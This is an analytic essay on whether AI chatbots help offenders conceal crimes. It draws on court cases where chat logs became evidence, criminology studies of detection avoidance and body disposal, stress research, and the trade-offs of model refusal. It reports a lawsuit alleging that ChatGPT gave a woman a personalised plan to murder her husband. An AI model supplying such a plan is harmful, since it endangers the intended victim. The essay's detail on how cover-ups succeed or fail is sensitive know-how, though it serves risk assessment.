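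The alleged question about a "missing endangered adult" looks like the first kind, because anyone whose roommate had disappeared might look up a term that the police were using. A question about disposing of a body, days before a disappearance, looks much more like the second. But prosecutors choose what to quote from a history that may be very long, and many people will have typed something over the years that would look sinister after a death. If one innocent person in 100 has such a question somewhere in their history, the ratio in the example drops from 500 to 5.

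Prosecutors and the defence disagree about how to read a question that Jonathan Rinderknecht allegedly asked ChatGPT after a fire had started. Federal prosecutors charged him with starting the fire, which later grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. After calling the emergency number to report it, he allegedly asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. Prosecutors say he was trying to create an innocent explanation for a fire he had lit on purpose. Rinderknecht has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Steve Haney, told Levenson that the logs "are neither a confession nor a crime scene", and by May 2026 he had asked the court to exclude some of the ChatGPT evidence.

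If the prosecutors are right, he asked the question as part of a cover-up and meant it to be read later. That would make chat logs a less candid record than they appear. Most users whose logs have reached court do not seem to have considered that someone else might read them. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and lawyer, told Levenson that suspects expect their conversations to stay confidential and so ask very direct questions.

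### Whether asking costs more than the answer gains

In one civil case, a tire salesman's question to ChatGPT gave the other side new evidence against him. While a former employer in Michigan was suing him, he asked whether his email provider could still retrieve a message he had deleted a year earlier. His own lawyer later volunteered a complete search of his devices, and the employer found the conversation and argued that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge ruled that his conduct was "compelling evidence" of intentionally holding back information and awarded the employer part of its legal costs. The email was already gone when he asked, so ChatGPT's answer could not have helped him remove it.

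The formula for extra escapes can be extended to cover this risk. Suppose that advice would raise the chance of escaping from p₀ to p₀ + g if nobody ever read the log. Let q be the chance that the log convicts someone who would otherwise have escaped. Then:

p₁ = (1 − q) × (p₀ + g)

Asking leaves the person worse off when q is greater than g / (p₀ + g). The table applies this threshold to the invented chances of escape used earlier for the first two views, taking them as the chances if no one reads the log.

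| | Without AI | With advice, log unread | Asking backfires if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, first view | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Planner, second view | 60% | 64% | 6% |
| Improviser, first view | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Improviser, second view | 5% | 25% | 80% |

On either view, a planner's gain is wiped out at a lower risk of discovery than an improviser's. Improvisers would probably have been caught anyway, so they lose less by confessing to a chatbot than planners, who had a fair chance of escaping. The table also leaves out sentencing. A log that proves premeditation can lead to a more serious charge, which makes a planner's questions even riskier.

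But q probably differs between the two groups, because it depends on why the person would otherwise have escaped. If the police suspected someone but lacked proof, a log on that person's phone could easily decide the case. If nobody suspected them, or nobody noticed the offence, the police have no reason to look at the phone, and q is close to zero unless the AI company alerts them. In all three murder and vandalism cases, the police appear to have had their suspect before they had the log.

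A chat log mainly endangers people who are already under suspicion. It poses less risk to a planner whose precautions keep the offence from being noticed, because investigators may never read it. The risk is greater for someone like Schaefer, whose offence was obvious by morning and who had to get through a police interview while carrying the evidence. The overall balance depends on how many planners never come under suspicion, which court records don't show.

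### Only people who were caught appear

Everyone in these cases came to the attention of investigators or of an opponent in a lawsuit. People who asked a chatbot for help, followed the advice and escaped do not appear in court files. If 1,000 people ask such questions in a year, newspapers will report only on those who are caught, and the stories will look much the same whether 50 people escape or 900. A run of incriminating logs therefore does not show that asking a chatbot usually gets people caught.

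Even among people who were caught, the cases that become public are a selected sample. Waldvogel and De Vynck point out that neither the police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present all the evidence they obtain. Prosecutors have little reason to show a jury a conversation in which the defendant asked something harmless, or in which the chatbot refused and the matter ended there, and reporters prefer to cover the strangest questions.

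The missing cases are probably not split evenly between the two phases. Successful advance concealment can keep an offence from being recognised at all, as with the killings that Ferguson and McKinley found among deaths first attributed to other causes, whereas a successful cover-up of a known offence leaves an unsolved case. This would under-represent planners in the record relative to improvisers, and make early help look rarer and less useful than it is. Prosecution somewhat offsets this, because a question asked beforehand is such good evidence of premeditation that prosecutors will use it whenever they have it. Nobody has measured either effect.

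To find out whether AI advice helps people escape, a researcher would need to compare what happened to people who asked for it and to similar people who did not, including those who were never caught. The closest thing to an escape in these logs is a remark by Schaefer, which the Independent quotes from the court papers: "I got away w it last year." Even if that was true, nothing in the reports suggests that a chatbot had helped him.

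## Whether cleaning up works once evidence exists

Most killings are discovered even if the killer is never identified. Homicide researchers can therefore study some of the offenders who never appear in court records by comparing solved cases with unsolved ones. In *No body, no crime?*, Beauregard and Martineau (2014) compared 250 solved and 100 unsolved sexual homicides in Canada. After controlling for certain victim characteristics, they found that precautions did not seem to improve an offender's chance of escaping the police. Some behaviour at the crime scene may have delayed the discovery of the victim and therefore the arrest.

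If that holds more widely, even excellent advice on cleaning up would mostly delay an offender's capture. But the result is hard to interpret, because offenders who clean up successfully also hide the clean-up.

### Solved and unsolved killings in Victoria

*The role of detection avoidance behaviour in solving Australian homicides* (McKinley and Ferguson, 2021) compared 116 unsolved homicides in Victoria with 35 solved ones. The unsolved cases came from a media outlet's database and the solved ones from court documents. About 71% of the cases in each group involved some known detection avoidance. The study does not separate the phases, but most of its categories fit roughly into one.

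| Phase | Known behaviour | Unsolved cases | Solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Planning the homicide | 30.2% | 25.7% |
| During | Protecting the offender's identity | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| During | Controlling the victim or the surroundings | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| During | Abducting the victim | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| After | Hiding, moving or covering the body | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| After | Destroying or removing evidence | 12.9% | 68.6% |
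| After | Staging the scene or making a false report | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| After | Leaving the country | 3.4% | 0% |

(One case can appear in several rows. The staging row adds up two of the study's categories and assumes no case fell into both.) The sorting is imperfect because an offender who wears a disguise has usually brought it along, and a planner may have worked out the cleanup in advance.

The figures for destroying evidence differ far more than any others. Taken at face value, they suggest that offenders who destroy evidence usually get caught. Solved cases also involved more kinds of avoidance. Among cases with any known avoidance, the study's counts work out at an average of 2.4 kinds in solved cases and 1.4 in unsolved ones. (The published averages, 1.71 and 1.42, make the gap look smaller because the first also counts solved cases with no known avoidance.)

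Known planning was slightly more common in the unsolved cases, but only nine of the solved cases involved it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Thirty-five of the unsolved killings were gang or organised crime executions, which may stay unsolved because witnesses are afraid to talk, however well the killer planned.

### How successful cleanup drops out of the data

By the time a court has convicted someone, it may have heard a confession, forensic evidence and testimony from people who saw the offender afterwards. In an unsolved case, investigators know only what they could work out without the offender. McKinley and Ferguson acknowledge this difference and describe their figures for unsolved cases as conservative. In one unsolved killing, investigators suspected that the offender had removed evidence but could not confirm it.

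An invented example shows how misleading the records can be. Suppose 200 people each kill someone and half of them clean up. Of those who clean up, 40% escape, compared with 20% of the rest, so cleaning up doubles the chance of escape. Investigators learn about the cleanup in 90% of the solved cases where it happened, but only 15% of the unsolved ones.

| | Solved cases | Unsolved cases |
|---|---|---|
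| All cases | 140 | 60 |
| Offender cleaned up | 60 (43%) | 40 (67%) |
| Investigators know about it | 54 (39%) | 6 (10%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that cleaning up gets people caught.

The Victorian figures give a rough idea of how strong this bias would have to be. Suppose the courts learned of all the evidence destruction in the solved cases, and offenders in the unsolved cases destroyed evidence just as often. Then investigators must have missed about four in five instances there. If they missed more than that, offenders who destroyed evidence escaped more often than those who did not. Missing four in five is a lot, but it seems possible when there is no suspect and sometimes no crime scene.

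Investigators who find a body are less likely to overlook what the offender did with it, and on this measure the solved and unsolved cases barely differ. But McKinley and Ferguson excluded 21 suspicious disappearances from the unsolved group because nobody had found a body and other evidence of a homicide was lacking. If all 21 were killings in which the offender hid the body, the figure for unsolved cases would rise from 30% to 41%, though some may not have been killings.

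Another bias comes from who cleans up. A stranger has less reason to hide a body than a husband whom the police will question first. *Body Disposal in Homicide*, by Flores, Kim and colleagues, covers 119 closed American cases in which the offender had moved or hidden the victim's body. Strangers had left the body unconcealed in 72% of their cases, and intimate partners in 17%. If the people with the most obvious links to the victim clean up most, cleanup will be common in cases the police would have solved anyway, and it will look less effective than it is. In an older Australian comparison, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Report identifies factors affecting homicide solvability* (2020) found that unsolved homicides happened during another crime and away from homes more often than solved ones did. In those circumstances, the killer is more likely to be a stranger.

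Even the word "unsolved" is ambiguous. McKinley and Ferguson count a case as unsolved if nobody has been convicted, including cases where a suspect died or a jury acquitted, so some of these offenders may have been detected but not punished. Beauregard and Martineau also distrust case status, because it depends on administrative rules and on when someone entered the data. They prefer to count the days until someone finds the body.

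Homicides in which no body is found are the best evidence that a cover-up can work. Ferguson and Pooley (2019), in *Comparing Solved and Unsolved No-Body Homicides in Australia*, examined 55 of these cases and report that about 42% were solved, whereas police solve nearly 90% of Australian homicides overall. The true figure for killings without a body may be lower, since a disappearance with no other evidence often doesn't count as a homicide. Hiding the body probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because some of these killers belonged to organised crime groups or had killed before. But the size of the gap suggests that cleaning up sometimes helps.

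### How cleaning up backfires

Some offenders make things worse for themselves, since late tampering leaves fresh traces. Flores and colleagues point out that moving a body carries a significant risk of discovery. The offender takes that risk to lower another, and may misjudge which is greater.

McKinley and Ferguson suggest that once investigators recognise tampering, it becomes circumstantial evidence and opens new lines of inquiry. It can narrow the list of suspects to people who had access, time and a reason to hide their connection with the victim. It also suggests guilty knowledge, so someone who caused a death by accident, and might have had a believable defence, will find it much harder to persuade a jury after hiding the evidence.

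Lies to investigators are a particular weakness. *Australian no-body homicides* (Ferguson and Pooley, 2019) examined 25 solved killings in which no part of the victim's body had been recovered. These offenders had managed what is probably the hardest part of a cover-up. Investigators solved the cases through confessions, trophies that killers had kept, and physical evidence that disproved what suspects had told them. Confessions also led to the body in 19% of the American cases that Flores and colleagues studied. Better advice about physical evidence would not have prevented a confession, and Schaefer's case suggests that advice to keep quiet might not have either.

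Preparing to conceal an offence can also backfire, even before the offence happens. The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2023) describes five case studies of men who killed their partners and tried to pass the deaths off as accidents, suicides or disappearances. The criminologists Claire Ferguson and Freya McLachlan found that such men may reveal the plan beforehand, for example by threatening to kill their partner and telling her how they would conceal it. Anyone who hears of such a threat and takes it seriously may be able to prevent the killing.

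### What planning and expertise add

If knowing how investigations work made escape likely, police officers who kill should escape unusually often. *Forensically aware offenders and homicide investigations* (Ferguson, 2019) examined 22 murderers with police training. They appeared to use many methods to avoid detection, depending on their relationship with the victim and whether they staged the scene. Many had planned or threatened the killing, had a history of deception, or interfered with the investigation. *Doing Away with the Missus*, a conference paper, looked at five solved murders that police officers had staged to look like something else. The staging may have been more sophisticated than in other staged murders, and the killings less often took place during an argument.

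These officers seem to have had both knowledge and planning, so researchers cannot easily tell which made the difference. They also cannot calculate a rate of escape, because an officer who successfully passed off a murder as an accident would not be in either sample. The studies do show that expertise doesn't guarantee escape. In the five staged murders, the officers commonly knew their victims, often through an intimate relationship, and training could not remove that connection.

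A chatbot might give someone improvising a cover-up some of the facts these officers knew, but not their years of practice, familiarity with local colleagues or chance to interfere from inside the investigation. If police training adds only a little to the chance of escape, advice in the aftermath should add less. Even if training adds a lot, advice might add little, because much of the benefit could come from the access and practice.

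Picking up facts from television doesn't seem to help people cover up a crime. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The CSI effect* (2017) describes a German project on whether crime dramas teach people to hide crimes. The psychologists compared rates of solved crime before and after the series *CSI* began, and asked 24 prisoners for their opinion. They then had fans of such programmes and people who didn't watch them clean up a mock murder scene, and gave 120 people a similar task with a doll's house. They found no evidence that viewers were better at hiding crimes. In the doll's house test, more educated people did better, and those in technical jobs appeared to have some advantage.

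General competence may therefore matter more than scattered bits of forensic knowledge. However, the experiment is a poor guide to AI help because a chatbot, unlike a television programme, can answer questions about the particular scene. The participants also had nothing to fear if they failed.

Direct comparisons of planned and unplanned killings would be more useful, but the available studies only come close. In the American cases, Flores and colleagues counted the disposal of the body as preplanned only if the offender had clearly said so, which was true of 19%. Planning was linked to where offenders left the body, but the article does not compare how long planned and unplanned concealment lasted. *The Action System Model*, a study of 448 Spanish homicides, found that a carefully planned and forensically cautious type was dominant in 1.3% of them. *Expressiveness and Instrumentality of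 Crime Scene Behavior in Spanish Homicides*, which also covered 448 cases, reports that the police usually found the weapon in the most impulsive type of killing.

*Is There an “Expert” Stranger Rapist?* (Chopin, Paquette and Beauregard, 2021) analysed 1,551 solved rapes by strangers in France. About 56% of the offenders used at least one strategy to avoid detection, and those who had targeted their victim beforehand were more likely to do so. Only 7% removed or destroyed forensic evidence. The earlier Canadian study of 222 rapes similarly concluded that offenders may take more care in preparing than afterwards.

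This neglect of the aftermath could leave a lot of room for advice to improve what offenders do. McLachlan and Ferguson, in *Rates and Features of Detection Avoidance in Intimate Partner Femicide in Australia*, found evidence of detection avoidance in only 43 of 100 killings of women by their partners in Queensland. But taking more precautions may not help offenders escape more often. In the research that Chopin and colleagues review, precautions are only weakly associated with whether the police solve a sexual crime. The circumstances of the crime, problems in the investigation and luck seem to matter more. The French cases cannot show whether precautions work, since all of them were solved and the most skilful offenders may be missing.

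### Escape and delay

Many offenders who hide evidence gain some time before the police catch them. In the American cases, people found 47% of the bodies within two days of the killing, another 30% within two weeks, and the rest later.

Delays can be much longer when several people hide a body together. Australian Catholic University's *One day to hide and 300 to find* describes research by the criminologist Nathan Ryan on 36 such cases in Australia. About half of the victims were found within 22 days, but the average was 289 days because a few cases took years. The longest took 3,315 days, or about nine years. Ryan drew on sentencing and appeal documents, so at least one person in each case ended up in court, even after a long delay.

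The groups took an average of 30 hours after the killing to dispose of the body, far longer than the hour the driver had after the collision. That is enough time to consult a chatbot many times, but also for members of the group to disagree or talk to someone else.

Delaying discovery of a crime can help an offender escape if evidence decays in the meantime. Reale and Beauregard (2019), in *Body Recovery After the “First 48”*, found that some offenders in solved Canadian sexual homicides delayed discovery of the body beyond 48 hours through detection avoidance. Investigators regard the first 48 hours as critical. Police catch a suspect within that time in about half of solved Canadian homicides, and within a week in up to 70%.

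These figures do not prove that a delay of two days ruins an investigation. Some cases close quickly because they were easy, for example when a witness recognises the killer or the killer surrenders. The remaining cases would have been harder even if the police had found the body at once. Offenders do not control all of the delay either. Chai and Reale's *Counting the days*, a study of 269 sexual homicides, found that the victim's characteristics and the time and place also affected how long a body went undiscovered.

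Time can also work against the offender. *Investigating Homicide*, a study of England and Wales, reports that scientific and technological advances have played a key role in solving old cases but have also created new difficulties for investigators. QUT (2020) reported that Queensland police had reopened and solved 17 cold cases in recent years.

The same source describes a woman who was reported missing in Western Australia in 1999. The police closed the file after nine months and reopened it in 2007. Almost 20 years passed before her death was officially classed as an unsolved homicide, and her body has never been found. Her killer gained eight years without a homicide investigation, but it is still unknown whether they have escaped for good.

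The uplift a test measures therefore depends on when the count is taken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after two days 50 of 100 offenders without AI help are still unidentified, compared with 70 of 100 with it. After a year, 20 remain unidentified in each group. The advice has helped 20 more offenders avoid identification at two days, but none at one year. If the concern is unsolved crime, the formula for extra escapes should use the one-year figure.

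The two-day delay matters if the offender can do more harm before arrest. A killer may attack someone else in that time, and the victim's family must wait longer to learn what happened. The bookkeeper's thefts continue until someone notices, so the main purpose of covering them up is delay.

### The most that good advice could achieve

National figures roughly indicate a killer's chance of escaping without AI. McKinley and Ferguson report that 10.5% of homicides in Australia remain unsolved. For the Netherlands, *Unravelling the Homicide Drop* reports 826 uncleared cases out of 4,849 over 25 years, or 17%. These rates include both killers who planned and killers who improvised, and a person with an obvious link to the victim probably has a lower chance than average.

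Australian homicides without a body give a very rough upper limit on how much covering up a killing can help. About 58% of them were unsolved, so a near-perfect cover-up might raise the chance of escape from around 10% to at most 58%. The figure for a typical improviser is almost certainly much lower, because some of the offenders in those cases had criminal experience or organised help, and may have planned the concealment before the killing. Even with good advice, an improviser can't remove evidence that other people hold. Network intruders have the same problem when records sit on machines they do not control.

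The Canadian result suggests that cleaning up usually increases the chance of escape only slightly. The true increase could be larger because of recording bias, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is. For sudden killings, the first view's assumption that p₁ stays close to p₀ therefore looks more plausible than the second view's assumption of a large improvement. An offender who improvises and follows good advice is more likely to delay discovery, perhaps by days or weeks, than to avoid arrest altogether.

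Advice to a planner could in principle achieve more, because the planner can still affect whether anyone recognises the death as a killing. But killings that are never recognised appear in neither the solved nor the unsolved figures, so the claim that planners could gain more rests mainly on this reasoning. The delays and misclassified deaths documented by researchers give it modest support, and the small difference in known planning in Victoria gives it almost no support.

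Homicide is also a hard test because police investigate few other crimes as thoroughly. For minor offences such as damaging a parked car, p₀ may already be so high that even perfect advice could add little.

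## Whether a person under stress can use advice in the moment

Someone too frightened to follow good advice on a cover-up will get little use from it. In the formula for extra escapes, this affects a, the share of people who get a usable answer and act on it. Research from other settings is mixed. Bystanders who call an ambulance often manage to start chest compressions by following a stranger's instructions, even when they are very distressed. Calm volunteers who asked AI models about medical symptoms did no better than people who looked things up in their usual way. This is most likely because an ambulance call handler leads the conversation, while a chatbot mostly leaves that to the user.

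### What stress does to thinking

Acute stress is a short-term reaction to a threat or challenge that makes people more anxious and releases hormones such as cortisol (*Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*). Psychologists often study it by putting volunteers under stress in a laboratory and then testing how well they plan, concentrate and switch between tasks. In *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016) gave 20 people a computerised test of paced mental addition while another 20 rested. The test raised heart rates, so it did cause stress. Starcke and colleagues report that the effects found in earlier research varied in size and direction.

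The psychologist Grant Shields and colleagues pooled many such experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Dang's (2017) summary in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ideas. It also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back an automatic response. Dang disputes the last two findings, arguing that the meta-analysis put several tests in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defends the categories as based on previous research. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports an exception to the overall pattern, a brief improvement in switching between tasks.

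Stress can also affect choices. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a second meta-analysis, on decisions under uncertainty, in which stress made a significant difference only when chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Stressed people may give too much weight to a large immediate reward, or choose without considering all the options. A driver deciding whether to leave the scene of a collision faces this kind of choice, because leaving brings immediate relief and any penalty comes later.

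The findings on memory and flexibility probably apply to someone who has just committed an offence. That person may forget to mention an important fact, lose track of a long answer or stick to a first plan after it has stopped making sense. The size of these effects is much less certain, because doing timed arithmetic is very different from having just killed someone. The finding about holding back automatic responses is only weak evidence that stress helps a suspect keep quiet, because researchers disagree about which tests measure that ability.

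We can also learn little from these experiments about people who are drunk. Intoxicated offenders took fewer precautions in the Canadian study of rapes, but they might still have been able to follow instructions. Schaefer managed an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT while drunk.

### Frightened callers who followed instructions

When someone's heart stops, a call handler can talk a bystander through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), mainly pressing hard and fast on the patient's chest. Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*, reviewed 14 studies covering about 661,000 cardiac arrests outside hospital. In the five studies that reported the figure, a median of 70% of call handlers' attempts to give instructions led to CPR.

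| Median survival without serious brain damage | CPR guided by a call handler | CPR started without guidance | No bystander CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| At hospital discharge (four studies) | 7.0% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| After one month (three studies) | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

Guidance seems to help, though guided bystanders did clearly worse than unguided ones in the one-month studies. But patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, and those who received no CPR may have had worse chances to begin with, for example because nobody saw them collapse. The guided group also includes only callers who went on to perform CPR, so its results don't cover patients whose callers heard the instructions but did not act.

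Distress does not seem to stop most callers from starting CPR. For *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023), observers listened to 655 Danish emergency calls and judged whether each caller was emotionally stressed. Chest compressions began in 76.8% of the calls with a stressed caller and 73.9% of the others. The stressed callers took 18 seconds longer to start, a difference that could be due to chance.

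This does not show that stress does no harm, because the two groups differed in other ways. A third of the calm callers were health professionals, compared with 2% of the stressed ones. Call handlers were also more likely to keep encouraging stressed callers and to tell them how fast and how deep to press. This guidance may have made up for some of the effects of stress.

In *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) excluded health professionals and analysed 200 Scottish calls in which the call handler gave instructions. Callers or others at the scene performed CPR in 94% of these calls. Half began within about 50 seconds of the instruction, but the longest delay was more than seven minutes.

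Anger and doubt both slowed callers down. The median delay was 100 seconds when callers expressed anger and 50 seconds when they did not. It was 127 seconds for callers who said they didn't know how to do CPR, and 110 for those worried about causing harm. Of the 66 callers who doubted they were physically able to follow the call handler's instructions, 50 still performed CPR. But there may be a limit to what guidance can achieve. Farquharson and colleagues cite a study in which the 8% of callers who were hysterical were significantly less likely to perform CPR.

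The Scottish call handlers worked from a standard script. They asked whether the patient was conscious and breathing normally, told the caller to lay the patient flat, and then explained how to start compressions. Callers did not have to know in advance which facts mattered or remember the whole procedure. Advice given this way puts little strain on working memory and flexibility, which stress seems to weaken.

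### Calm volunteers who gained nothing from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three AI models or to use their usual sources, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

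The models knew the answers to the second question, but most of their users did not end up with them.

| | Identified a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participants after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one, so uplift on this task was below 1. The models did not significantly change how often people chose the correct action. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

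Some of the loss came from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users later added more symptoms. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

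The table suggests that even more was lost after the model had given a correct answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking them out. An offender given three suggestions, only one of them good, could have the same difficulty.

Stress cannot explain these results. The participants were not ill, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios left out the urgency and fear of real symptoms. In this respect the participants were more like a planner than an improviser. A bookkeeper could also leave out the decisive fact or pick the wrong suggestion, but would have months to notice the mistake.

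The trial ran in autumn 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all far behind the models people use now. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. But a model that already identifies a relevant condition in 95% of cases has little to gain from more medical knowledge, so newer models would help people like these participants mainly by being better at finding out what is wrong and explaining what to do.

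People with some training do seem to benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with an AI model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better than untrained people which details to give a model and which of its suggestions to take seriously. If the same is true of crime, a chatbot may help an offender who already understands investigations more than it helps a novice, which would favour the first view.

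Law may be a closer comparison than medicine. Participants in *JudgmentLens* (2026) used the chatbot DeepSeek to help them understand a court judgment, and found it useful for questions they had already worked out. They still had to decide what to ask, check whether the answers covered the case and find the passages that supported them. A person who has just committed an offence would also need to decide what to ask and whether the answers covered their situation, but would have no court judgment to check them against.

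### Who leads the conversation

A call handler decides what to ask and what the caller should do next, but chatbots have tended to answer before asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with one trained to ask about the user's situation. In conversations about people's own health, the ordinary version asked no questions in 90% of its first replies.

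Newer models ask more questions, but they often give advice before getting answers. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients who began with vague messages (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Eight of the 12 first replies contained at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was, but nine gave advice on home care before the patient had answered anything. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice.

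The instruction did not produce the right questions. In one script, the patient described vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. With the instruction, only one of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or medication. The test was small, with each script run once per model and condition, but it suggests that it is quite easy to make a model lead a conversation and harder to make it lead well.

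Questions also do little good if the user never reaches them. In one of Sayres and colleagues' early studies, only one of ten people directly answered the model's questions, which came in the middle or at the end of long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. Someone who has just crashed a car will probably have even less patience for a long reply. In another study, participants received questions for at least four turns before getting an answer, and all ten responded to them. Eight preferred this to an immediate answer.

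In the main trial, 130 people rated the question-asking version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which version to use in future. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, so the trial does not show whether people ended up better informed.

Being asked questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen, such as a deadline for installing a lock.

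| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were more likely to miss a fault if it concerned something the chatbot had asked about. They may have felt that it understood them and seen less need to check. This could help an offender act sooner on sound advice, but they would also be less likely to notice wrong advice before leaving new evidence.

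These results give a rough estimate of *a* for improvisers. Suppose models refuse half of all requests for help with a cover-up. If about a third of the people who get advice manage to use it, as in the medical trial, *a* is roughly 0.17. If 70% manage it, as with emergency calls, *a* is 0.35. The first view assumed 0.2 and the second 0.4, so part of their disagreement may be about how well a chatbot can lead a user. Both estimates are probably too high, because some participants in the medical trial would have named the right condition without any help, and CPR is a single well-tested procedure that a caller can learn in a minute.

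### Voice, cameras and agents

A voice AI model resembles a call handler more closely than a text chatbot does. A shaking user doesn't have to type, and the model can give one instruction at a time. But spoken communication broke down in some way in 48% of the Scottish calls, for example because the line was poor or the caller had to put the phone down to follow an instruction.

A camera could show details that people leave out because they don't know they are worth mentioning. The review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* includes a South Korean study that compared video guidance for CPR with audio alone. The benefits it lists include immediate feedback and a better view of the patient's condition. However, the human watching the video knew what a patient in cardiac arrest looks like. An AI model would have to recognise what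 mattered at the scene of an offence, and the user would have to point the camera at it.

AI agents carry out tasks instead of describing them, so they could help a person who is too stressed to follow good advice. The user would not have to choose between suggestions or remember a series of steps. But an agent can act only on systems it can access. It might alter a bookkeeper's records, for example, but could do nothing about a dented car. Agents therefore seem more likely to make up for the effects of stress when an offence takes place largely on computers.

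Being led through a conversation also takes time. The medical and shopping trials did not hurry anyone. Sayres and colleagues asked people to spend at least three minutes with each model, and Zheng and colleagues made them wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. Even with a trained call handler, the Scottish callers took a median of 151 seconds from confirming the cardiac arrest to the first compression. A driver who decides within moments whether to stay or leave may have left before a chatbot finishes its questions.

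### How far the comparison holds for offenders

None of these studies observed offenders, so applying them to a cover-up relies on analogy. The analogy is probably strongest for simple advice. A frightened driver could follow instructions to call an ambulance, or to say nothing until a lawyer arrives, about as easily as an emergency caller follows instructions to press on someone's chest.

Advice given in the moment works less well for hiding evidence than for CPR. CPR follows the same basic steps for most adults, and doing it imperfectly is usually better than doing nothing. A cover-up depends on the particular scene, and doing half of it can leave the offender worse off. Someone giving CPR can also tell the emergency call handler whether the patient has started breathing, while someone hiding evidence gets no such feedback and may learn of a mistake only when the police arrive.

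Offenders also have a reason not to answer questions. Scottish call handlers begin by confirming the caller's location and phone number, which a person hiding an offence would be reluctant to give anyone. If an offender lies to a chatbot or leaves things out, its advice will be worse, as it was when the volunteers in the medical trial gave incomplete symptoms. If a chatbot asked questions as well as a call handler does, and an improviser answered truthfully, it could give much better advice, but the chat log would also contain a fuller account of the offence that investigators could use as evidence.

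## How AI models respond before and after the act

If a model refuses to give instructions, even an improviser calm enough to follow them gets no help. A refusal hinders planners less, since they have time to look elsewhere, but it may prevent more, since the offence has not happened yet. It therefore matters whether models refuse more often before an offence or after it. Two studies come close to measuring this, but neither used matched requests from the two phases, and the models they tested are now old.

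### Why timing changes what a refusal does

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband and getting away with it. If that is true, ChatGPT answered her when a refusal might still have protected him. Schaefer, by contrast, had already damaged 17 cars, so a refusal could not have helped their owners.

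Refusing to help after the act can also do harm. A guilty person might ask "Do I have to talk to the police?", but so might a witness, a driver who has reported an accident, or a suspect who did nothing wrong. All of them have a right to know the answer, and some will have nobody else to ask at the time.

People can also ask about crime beforehand for innocent reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company wants ChatGPT to discuss violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive purposes, while leaving out detailed instructions that could help someone carry it out. This approach suits questions about planning, because a historian rarely needs those instructions. It is harder to apply after a crime, because a person who needs a lawyer and a person who wants to mislead the police both want specific advice about their own situation.

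A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let p be the chance that the person asking will misuse the answer, h the harm the answer then does, and b the benefit to someone who asks for a legitimate reason. Refusing does more good than harm when:

p > b / (b + h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misused answer before an offence does 100 units of harm and an innocent person gains 1 unit from it. The model should refuse if more than about 1% of the people asking would misuse the answer. Afterwards, an answer can no longer help someone commit the offence, so the harm might be 10 units, and someone in legal trouble might gain 5. Refusing is then right only if more than a third of the people asking would misuse the answer. Models don't do this calculation, but the companies that train them have to make a similar trade-off. The difference shrinks if the harm is continuing, as in the bookkeeper's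 fraud.

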